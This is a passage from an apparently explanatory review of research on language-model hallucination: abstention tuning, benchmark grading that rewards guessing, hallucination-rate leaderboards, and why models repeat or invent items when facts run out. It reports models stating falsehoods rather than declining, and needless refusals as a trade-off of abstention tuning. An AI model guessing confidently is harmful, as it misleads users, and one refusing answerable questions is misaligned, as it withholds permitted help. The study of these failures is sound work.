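An and colleagues divided the questions into ten equal groups by distance from the boundary. In the nearest group, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than guessing. They call this region the gray zone. Their method, GeoDe, measures the distances for a new set of questions and keeps only the farthest 25%. It labels each question as known or unknown by its side of the boundary. It then tunes the model on the known questions paired with their correct answers and the unknown ones paired with "I don't know".

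The final score is the harmonic mean of two measures, multiplied by 100, so it is low if either measure is low. The first rewards correct answers to questions the original model could answer, and penalises wrong answers and needless refusals. The second rewards declining questions that model couldn't answer. The table compares GeoDe with R-Tuning, which labels questions by correctness and does no filtering. The researchers tuned the models only on TriviaQA.

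| Test questions | Llama 3, R-Tuning | Llama 3, GeoDe | Qwen3, R-Tuning | Qwen3, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe improves every score, by between 0.5 and 5.3 points. The distance seems to matter, because Qwen3's score on TriviaQA fell to 74.6 when An and colleagues tuned the model on questions at a middle distance and to 73.2 with the nearest ones. But a simpler filter gets part of the benefit without using hidden states. Keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none gave a score of 76.2, compared with 75.6 for a second version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state after the answer.

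Filtering also doesn't shrink the gray zone. It removes ambiguous questions from the training set, but users will still ask them, and the model's hidden states for these questions contain little that would help it choose between answering and declining. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, Llama 3 originally answered only 6.8% correctly. After GeoDe, it scored 94.8 for declining questions it didn't know but only 18.4 for answering those it did. The difficulty on such a test is picking out the few questions the model can answer, since declining nearly everything is easy.

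An and colleagues also varied the proportion of answerable questions in a training set of 20,000. Correct answers and hallucinations both increased with that proportion. They conclude that abstention tuning can't eliminate needless refusals and hallucinations at the same time. Developers have to compromise between the two, and the way the industry grades models influences their choice.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

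Suppose a model's best guess at Gleditsch's year of birth has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0, and guessing would still earn more on average if the chance of being right were 1%.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining to answer is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. This can have a large effect on test scores. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. One declines the other 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses, gets a quarter of them right and scores 70, but also makes 30 false statements.

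Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much as long as developers compete mainly on benchmarks like these.

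They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline. An answer with an 80% chance would earn 0.2 points. With a threshold of 0.5, a mistake costs 1 point, and the guesser in the example above drops from 70 to 40.

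Stating the confidence threshold also allows a more direct test of whether a model uses an estimate of its own accuracy to decide when to answer. As the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, the model should decline more often, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A model that declines equally often at every threshold may only have learned which kinds of question to refuse.

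The proof concerns the best strategy for a given scoring rule. It doesn't show how much of real models' guessing is due to benchmark scores. Testing that would require training the same model under both kinds of grading. The abstention-tuning results do show that rewarding different replies changes how often a model guesses. There is a reasonable objection to using penalties everywhere. Kalai and colleagues would add thresholds to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, but Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that attempts that might fail are useful in coding. A programmer can run a doubtful repair to see whether it works, but a reader can't check a false year of birth as quickly.

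### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. The models have no search engine or other tools, and are told to make it clear if they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

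The company publishes three main figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The third is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often it answered the rest incorrectly. In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of questions incorrectly, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% incorrectly, for a net score of about −6. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate but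 did not consistently hallucinate less.

A year later, hallucination rates still differed widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the current version of the test, reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at its high effort setting. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a much higher rate.

Fable's accuracy was 79% and its net score was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, and this share is its estimated hallucination rate. A user would still see fewer false answers from Fable than from many models with lower rates, because Fable answers more questions correctly.

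A low rate is not evidence of knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. If, in every hundred questions, Fable learned the answer to one it had previously declined, it would have 12 wrong answers out of 20 questions not answered correctly, instead of 12 out of 21, and its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

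The quirk affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of unanswered or partly answered questions (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. The 5% weight gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. But in the example above, the model's combined score on the two parts would fall from about 10.04 points to 10.00, even though it had learned something and made no new mistakes.

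A change in the hallucination rate is more informative when accuracy is also known. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. If Astra had declined more questions at random, it would have lost correct answers too. It probably declined mostly questions it would have gotten wrong, although it may also have been able to answer more questions correctly, which could have hidden some needless refusals. Both rates come from the original test and can't be compared directly with the newer figures for Argon and Fable, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and leaving 3,000.

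Such a large drop between successive models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and that a high rate of guessing does not prove the model lacks an internal signal. The instructions may add to the differences between models because they include no measure of how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. One model might answer when it is 30% sure and another only when it is 90% sure, though both could have equally good information about their own limits. Testing each model at several stated confidence thresholds would help separate its caution from its ability to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

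AA-Omniscience also can't show whether the missing answers were absent from the training data. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025, so recent training cutoffs can't explain most of the failures. The facts come from published, authoritative sources, and a large web corpus might well contain many of these sources. A model may fail because the corpus has too little text about the fact, or because it encoded the fact but can't recall it, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts from Wikipedia. "I don't know" would be an honest reply in both cases, but it would reveal a limit of coverage only in the first.

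## Repetition and invention when facts run out

A model that lacks an answer and doesn't decline still produces text. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) argues that three well-known faults are fallbacks for this situation. The model may repeat something it has already written, produce degenerate text that follows an empty pattern (such as the same sentence with small changes), or hallucinate something new. The paper proposes that weaker models rely on the simpler fallbacks. If the paper is right, an observer who sees only the model's output could treat repetition as a sign of missing knowledge.

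### Asking for more answers than exist

Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 trivia questions about facts that are very common on the web. Each prompt asked for 25 answers, but no question had more than 15 correct ones (an appendix gives the limit as 10). One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and ended with "1." for the model to continue. A second set had 100 list questions with answers from Wikipedia, such as which manga Ryoichi Ikegami drew. A third set replaced the subjects of those questions with invented ones, such as the manga artist Haru Tanemura, so no answer could be right. The researchers also asked for biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of fame.

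A program marked every item in a list. The first time an item appeared, it counted as correct if it closely matched a known answer and as hallucinated if it didn't. Every later appearance counted as repeated, true or false. Suppose a model answers the Olympic question with blue, red, white, blue, green and white. The rings are blue, yellow, black, green and red on a white background, so the marks are correct, correct, hallucinated, repeated, correct and repeated. A model that names all five colours still has 20 lines left. It can fill them with falsehoods and repetitions, or it can stop or change the subject, which the researchers recorded separately.

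For the biographies, a program split the text into single claims, and GPT-3.5 checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page.

In one example from the paper, the model was asked to list 25 planets in our solar system. It named the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the remaining 12 lines by repeating the last four names. That makes eight correct items, five hallucinated and 12 repeated. The five "hallucinated" bodies all exist, and astronomers once classed each of them as a planet. The label therefore covers wrong answers based on real knowledge as well as invented ones.

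### Stronger models repeat less and invent more

The clearest comparison uses the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same way. The larger models gave more correct answers, more hallucinated ones and fewer repeated ones. The OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same pattern.

More training had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave more correct answers but also more hallucinations. Instruction tuning generally shifted models further from repetition to hallucination. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its tuned version more often stopped early or changed the subject, so it produced fewer items of every kind.

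With invented subjects, hallucinated items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under one billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. No title attributed to Haru Tanemura can be correct, so each one counts as a hallucination the first time it appears, and the hallucination rate measures how many different titles a model lists. In a full list of 25, 15% is about four titles and 30% is seven or eight. The smaller models also attributed nonexistent works to the artist on nearly every line, but they repeated the same few titles, so their lower hallucination rate does not mean they were more honest.

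The same trend appeared in biographies of very obscure people, where the models did not have to give a set number of facts. Larger Pythia models made more claims, and more of them were false. The automatic checker can miss or mislabel claims, and Ivgi and colleagues note that earlier work with the same tool found larger models more precise.

These results show that repetition is of limited use for detecting thin coverage. A filter that flags repeated lines would catch many of the smallest models' failures, but a stronger model can invent eight plausible manga titles that can't be distinguished from a real artist's works by the text alone. The absence of repetition is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the subject. Repetition isn't conclusive evidence of thin coverage either, because it has other causes, including the repetitive text in training corpora that *Repetitions are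 not all alike* (2025) describes.

### From true to false to repeated

The same order tends to appear within a single answer. Lists usually began with correct items, moved on to hallucinated ones and ended in repetition, as the list of planets did. Ivgi and colleagues gave correct items 3 points, hallucinated ones 2 and repeated ones 1, then measured how consistently the points followed the expected falling order from one item to the next. (As printed, their formula gives higher scores when points rise.) For every model and set of questions they tested, the order differed from random (p < 10⁻⁸).

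Part of this order is unavoidable, because an item can't count as repeated until it has appeared once, and a model that has given all the correct answers has none left to add. The finding that new false items usually come before repetitions is more informative, because a model could instead start repeating as soon as it ran out of correct answers.

The change is gradual in ordinary prose. The researchers measured repetition by dividing the number of distinct tokens in a text by its total number of tokens, so a 100-token text with 60 distinct tokens scores 0.6. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8. The weaker models' biographies of obscure people fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B started with mostly true claims, then invented her parents' names, restated her film roles in new words, and finally copied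 whole sentences.

### Why random sampling hides repetition

Most of these tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less probable tokens. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature, Pythia 12B repeated itself less but hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Another common sampling method had the same effect.

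A result about mathematical reasoning suggests why. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, consider a model that can either take a step forward or repeat itself. In its training data, the right step forward follows with probability 1 − p and a repetition with probability p. There are n possible steps, and the model can't tell which one is right. The best it can do is to give each step a probability of

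(1 − p) / n,

while repetition keeps the whole of p. If p is 0.3 and n is 5, each step gets 0.14. Greedy decoding then chooses repetition every time, even though the training data favoured progress by 70% to 30%.

With random sampling at these probabilities, the model would repeat itself 30% of the time, take the right step 14% of the time and take a wrong one 56% of the time. If recalling a list works similarly, sampling would replace many repetitions with false items, as Ivgi and colleagues observed. This similarity wouldn't explain the loss of correct answers. The researchers suggest that sampling can skip a correct answer that greedy decoding would have chosen, for example one whose first token has a probability of 0.51.

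Pipis and colleagues also found some of the same patterns in newer models, using problems from a high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its attempts, compared with 37% for a related model with 32 billion. Another small model looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. But a difficult problem isn't necessarily one that the training data cover thinly, and a model can loop because it failed to learn from ample text. In the calculation above, the training data contain the right step in most cases, but the model fails to learn when to use it.

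### Whether the prompts force the inventions

Asking for 25 colours in the Olympic rings is a poor test of coverage, because any large corpus describes the rings many times. The rings have only five colours, so a model that has named all five isn't missing any information. The question falsely assumes there are more, and the model may add extra colours because it is following the instruction.

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, show that a required number can have this effect even when all the facts are in the prompt. They gave eight open models 558 real documents and asked for lists of items in them, such as the requests in an email. Some prompts included a template that set a minimum number of entries. When one email contained a single request and the template required at least three, Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a neighbouring sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

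Stating a minimum number of items raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4% when the documents contained fewer items than the minimum. It did not lengthen lists when the documents contained enough items. In cases where a model had produced exactly the right number of entries without a minimum, adding one made it pad the list 35% of the time. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the true items. Letting Qwen3.5-9B reason first made the padding worse, even though its reasoning mentioned the shortage in 88–89% of the padded cases.

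A form with a required field can have the same effect as a required number. *PhantomFill* (2026) asked models for information that their input did not contain. An instruction not to guess reduced invented answers from 39% to 4% when models could reply in prose. When the form required an answer, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested.

Ivgi and colleagues checked their design by removing the number 25 from the trivia prompts, and the trend remained. As the Pythia models got larger, repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while hallucinated ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Removing the number reduces the pressure to continue but doesn't eliminate it, because these base models rarely end a text before reaching a length limit.

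Ivgi and colleagues also tried showing base models how to stop, by putting three example lists before each question. One example asked for 25 moons of Mars, named Phobos and Deimos, and then changed the subject. The Pythia and OLMo models still hallucinated more than seven items per list on average. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models changed the subject much more often, in some cases leaving an average of 20 of the 25 lines unfilled. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them hallucinate more. The paper concludes that fallbacks are unavoidable in current models, but the Llama results suggest that some base models can stop when the prompt includes an example of stopping.

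### Invented subjects and newer models

Models can also fail to recall all the facts that an ordinary question requires. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduces 9,045 questions with three to ten correct answers each. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the roughly 30 models tested, with 36.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and false items. Giving nine other models the relevant Wikipedia page raised their scores by 34 to 65 points, so most of the difficulty was in recalling the facts.

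The wording of a question affects how often models treat an invented subject as real, even when the question doesn't require a set number of items. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only those that never occur in Dolma, an open corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Six widely used models gave a substantive answer to 33.4% of questions about what an invented term or name meant, but when asked whether it existed, they wrongly answered that it did in only 16.2% of cases.

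The model matters more. Gemma 3 12B answered 73.3% of all questions and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%, although the two are similar in size. The models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts, so some of this difference reflects general caution. Still, a range this wide is hard to explain if a model's strength alone determines its fallback.

Recent evidence on whether larger models invent less is mixed. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on requests for code that can't exist. When computing theory ruled out the request, the rate of made-up solutions fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with 80 billion or more. But when the request relied on a plausible but nonexistent software package for JavaScript or Rust, the largest models still made something up 85% of the time. The package test is much closer to detecting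 a limit of coverage, because the model has to recognise that a name is missing from what it learned, whereas it can identify a theoretical impossibility by reasoning.

### Whether false claims snowball

A false item could also make the next item more likely to be false, since the model continues from its own text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested this in long answers by models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families. A Claude model with web search checked the claims. The table gives results for Qwen3 on one set of open questions. The last column applies the relative increase to the starting rate and is approximate because the two figures come from different statistical fits.

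| Parameters | False claims at start | Relative increase by end | Implied rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their accuracy deteriorates faster, by up to 39 times as much as that of smaller models, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. The largest model is still the most accurate at the end of an answer. Its error rate rises by about 17 percentage points, compared with 15 to 23 for the other models above 0.6 billion parameters. The factor of 39 comes from a set of biographies on which 90% of the smaller model's claims were false at the start, so its error rate could have risen by only about a tenth before reaching 100%.

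The evidence that errors tend to follow other errors is better. In the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, and the ratio rose with model size. Difficult passages could cause some of this clustering, although the result also held when Chakrabarti looked only at answers with both true and false claims. Chakrabarti also ran a stronger model alongside the one being tested and made tokens less likely when the two models' probabilities for them differed by an unusual amount. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%. The method keeps the average disagreement between the models constant, but it depends on the stronger model's knowledge, so it can't show how well a model could correct itself.

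In the study, when a Qwen3 model began a false claim, the entropy of its next-token probabilities rose sharply, then fell halfway back within one token. Its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy, the measure Brzezinka used to detect errors, was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. A model that has invented a university for Ellen Gleditsch may therefore seem fairly confident when it goes on to name her professor there. A detector should check the first doubtful claim in an answer and flag the claims that depend on it as doubtful too, even if the model seems confident in them.

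### Thin coverage in sign-language generation

None of these studies varied the amount of training data about a subject while keeping the model the same. A study from outside language modelling comes closer. *Conditional Collapse in Sign Language Production* (Hong and Košecká, 2026) examines programs that turn a written sentence into the movements of a signing avatar. Such a program can collapse, producing much the same motion regardless of the sentence.

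To detect this, they converted each motion into a list of numbers and calculated

faithfulness ratio = average distance to the correct motion / average distance to a random sentence's motion.

A ratio of 1 means the output is no closer to the right signs than to those for some other sentence. Two people signing the same sentence also differ, so the researchers used human performances as a reference for each dataset.

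The same two types of program were also trained on How2Sign, which has 31,000 training sentences on many subjects, and on Phoenix-2014T, which has 7,000 from German weather forecasts. On How2Sign, the ratios in the main comparison were 0.95 to 1.00, well above the human reference of 0.85. On Phoenix, they were 0.81 to 0.85, slightly below the reference of 0.87. The larger collection gave the worse result, and doubling the number of How2Sign sentences from 13,000 to 26,000 hardly changed its result.

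Hong and Košecká attribute this to coverage, which here means how closely the training sentences resemble the test sentences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity between a test sentence and its nearest training sentence was 0.80 for How2Sign and 0.95 for Phoenix. They also tried copying the motion of the nearest training sentence. For How2Sign, the ratio stayed at about 0.98 even with 26,000 sentences to choose from, so the data contained little that a program could have reused.

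The two collections also differ in language, signers and range of subjects, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. Removing similar sentences from Phoenix until its coverage matched How2Sign's would be a more direct test. An older type of program collapsed on Phoenix too, with a ratio of 0.9999, so good coverage alone doesn't prevent collapse.

Collapse is also easy to miss in a single output. Among the researchers' own How2Sign programs, the one that scored best on a standard measure of realistic motion had a ratio of 1.00. Its movements were plausible but had almost nothing to do with the sentence. An observer could tell only by comparing its outputs for different sentences or checking them against the correct signs.

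## Other causes of repetitive text

When Ivgi and colleagues asked for more facts than a model could recall, the weaker models repeated themselves. But a repetition loop alone doesn't show that a model lacks facts. Loops can also come from the method used to pick tokens from the model's probabilities, from repetitive training text, and from the parts of the network that copy earlier text.

### Choosing the likeliest token

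*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) shows GPT-2 Large continuing a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable text overall, the model named a Mexican university and then repeated its name over and over. With random sampling from its full probabilities, the model wrote strange text about "Bolivian Cavalleros" but did not loop. Both outputs came from the same model with the same training data, so a difference in coverage can't explain why they differed.

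Loops persist because each repeat makes the next one more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and a random token generator, repeated each sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, in "I love oranges. I love oranges", they would compare the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off.

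The effect also appeared in the random sentences, such as one beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello", which contain no facts that could be missing from a corpus. It was stronger for sentences with a higher initial probability. This fits poorly with the idea that loops are a sign of unfamiliar subjects, although a model with few facts about a subject may also write bland, highly probable sentences.

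Newer models behave the same way. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested 11 open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. After 200 repetitions, the median probability of the token that continues the loop was above 99.8% in ten of the models and above 99.99% in five.

Probabilities this high interact badly with top-p sampling, a common method that Holtzman and colleagues introduced to avoid both loops and nonsense. It keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and samples from the set. Suppose p is 0.9 and the model is repeating a ten-token sentence in which each next token has a probability of 0.95. Each of these tokens reaches the threshold alone, so top-p sampling discards every alternative and the sentence repeats until the text reaches its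 length limit. With sampling from the full probabilities, the chance of completing one more copy is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

and the chance of completing ten more is about 0.006. In Chen and Wang's tests with p at 0.9, 71–100% of the passages had become inescapable by the last ten repetitions. None had under full sampling.

Those tests begin with a loop already under way, so they explain why a loop continues but not why it starts. When the models wrote freely under default settings, they looped much more often in structured text than in prose. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured text and in none of its responses to prompts for prose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. Structured text includes many short, similar lines, which are easy to repeat, but some of the prompts for it may also have required more facts.

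In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) examined how loops start. They had a Llama model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens, and 26.6% of the continuations looped under greedy decoding, compared with 5.9% under top-p sampling. They then went back to where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with other highly probable ones, and let the model continue. The greedy rate fell to 10.8%, so about three-fifths of the loops depended on a choice between plausible words. A model with nothing more to write about its subject would presumably have started looping again. The true share may be smaller than three-fifths, because the new continuations had fewer tokens left in which to loop.

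The researchers also pruned the model, removing parts of the network to reduce the computation it needs. Even after further training, about 63% of greedy continuations looped. Pruning can remove knowledge as well as distort probabilities, so this increase doesn't support one explanation over the other.

### Repetition in the training text

Decoding can't be the whole explanation, because some models loop much more than others under the same decoding method. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause in the training text. They measured repetition with rep-2, the share of neighbouring word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. "The cat sat, the cat sat" has five pairs, two of which repeat earlier ones, so its rep-2 is 40%.

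Researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, a measure of repetition, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, the models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. This is only a correlation, because texts that differ in repetitiveness probably also differ in subject and style.

Their second experiment is more informative because it kept the documents the same. During training, they hid many of the repeated words from the model's attention heads. In a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the rep-2 of the text each model wrote under greedy decoding, with human text from the same sources for comparison.

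| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% | 3.56% |
| Legal documents | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% | 2.77% |
| Web pages | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% | 4.53% |

The three models in each row were trained on the same corpus, so their coverage was identical. The model that repeated itself least was also worse at predicting new text (its perplexity on Wikipedia was 28.3, compared with 22.0 after ordinary training), so it is unlikely to have learned more facts. This is strong evidence that most of the repetition in these small models came from something other than missing knowledge.

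The experiment shows that a model has to learn to rely on repeated words before it repeats itself this much, but not that a developer would get the same benefit by deleting repetitive documents. Relying on repeated words is also useful, since an article that has mentioned brigadier generals will probably mention them again. When Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of topic words like these from an ordinary GPT-2, the model gave later occurrences noticeably lower probabilities. Words repeated for grammatical reasons were hardly affected. A loop may extend this pattern to whole sentences, which human writers almost never repeat back to back. Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia text.

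Li and colleagues found a similar link in a larger model. Text from Llama 2 7B had a rep-2 of 47.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5% reduced this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on a set made from Wikipedia, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. But the two sets also differ in other ways, and the first may have taught the model when to end an answer.

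These results make it harder to use loops as evidence about models with small or narrow corpora. Jiuting Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese corpus included dynastic histories, which use stock phrases for appointments and omens, and Buddhist sutras, which often repeat a passage with only a few words changed. A model trained on sutras should learn that one repeated line often leads to another. If it loops when continuing a sutra, it may be imitating the genre correctly, even if the corpus covers the subject extensively.

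Developers with little text also tend to train on it several times. Extra passes raise the probability a model gives to sentences it has memorised, and sentences with a high initial probability reinforce themselves most strongly, so the model could loop because it has learned a few texts too well. The findings of Li and colleagues don't apply directly, because extra passes don't add repetition within any one document. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of passes.

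### Circuits that copy text

Researchers have traced some of the copying to attention heads called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In the sequence "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head at the last "e" attends to the "c" that followed an earlier "e", which makes another "c" more probable. The head can do this without having learned anything about these letters in training. The same mechanism helps a model reuse a name or follow a pattern given in the prompt.

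Hiraoka and Inui (2024, *Repetition Neurons*) searched for individual neurons involved in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average activity in the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, mostly in the last layer and in the middle of the network.

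Switching these neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching them on in ordinary text caused loops. In one example, Gemma 2B finished its sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so general disruption of the network can have the same effect. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition but do not explain the rest.

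Developers can also use such signals in training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes sparse autoencoder features related to repetition. Because endless loops are rare in ordinary output, the team strengthened these features to produce looping text, then used that text as bad examples in reinforcement learning.

The text of a loop does not show which mechanism produced it. *Repetitions are not all alike* compares loops that arise naturally with loops induced by repetition in the prompt. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences from the Pile. With greedy decoding, the model looped in 82% of cases. For each natural loop, they wrote a second prompt that contained the looping words twice, and the model continued it with exactly the same words.

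The output was identical, but the model's probabilities differed. In natural loops, the model gave the text a high probability from the first cycle, while in prompted loops the probability started low and rose sharply once the context contained two copies. Two attention heads contributed to both types of loop. Many other heads each contributed a little to natural loops, while a few drove the prompted loops and others counteracted the repetition. With top-p sampling, natural loops often changed wording but kept repeating, while prompted loops tended to keep the same words.

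The design explains some of the difference in confidence, because a natural loop follows the text that led the model to choose those words, while the prompted version presents them without that text. Still, the high confidence of natural loops makes it harder to treat a loop as a sign of uncertainty. So does the high rate of looping, because the Pile is Pythia's own training corpus. Some of the sentences may concern obscure subjects, but it seems unlikely that the model lacked text on the subjects of four-fifths of them.

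### Loops that begin at a hard fact

Missing knowledge and copying circuits can also jointly cause repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 models often looped when listing long sets of facts. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans", a real constellation, 41 times. It looped on this question in seven of eight attempts with reasoning turned off. None of the four models looped when asked for the US states or the chemical elements, so length alone doesn't explain the failures.

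The researchers then edited a small part of each model, from two neurons in the smallest to about a thousand in the largest. On prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts. Three of the models listed about the same share of correct items as before and the smallest listed fewer, so the edits reduced repetition without supplying the missing facts.

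When the two larger models were allowed longer answers, they often moved from exact repetition to endless self-correction. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode, and at one point wrote "I am looping". An observer can correctly infer from this that the model could not recall the title, but not that the corpus lacked it. Lists of constellations and television episodes are common on the web, so these are probably failures of recall, like the ones Calderon and colleagues found.

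### Seventeen models and one shared corpus

If repetition in the training text fully determined looping, models trained on the same corpus should loop alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a simplified version of this prediction in 17 models. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds the most probable next token, drops the oldest, and repeats. The sequence may eventually settle on one token that repeats forever. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 starting pairs and called a model a "funnel" if at least 30% of them ended in such a repeat and at least 30% reached the same final token.

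Eight of the 17 models were funnels. The table shows four models of similar size that were all trained on the Pile.

| Model | Ended in an endless repeat | Reached the most common final token | That token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 43% | 43% | new line |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| RWKV-4 169M | 0% | 47% | new line |
| Mamba 130M | 0% | 57% | "The" |

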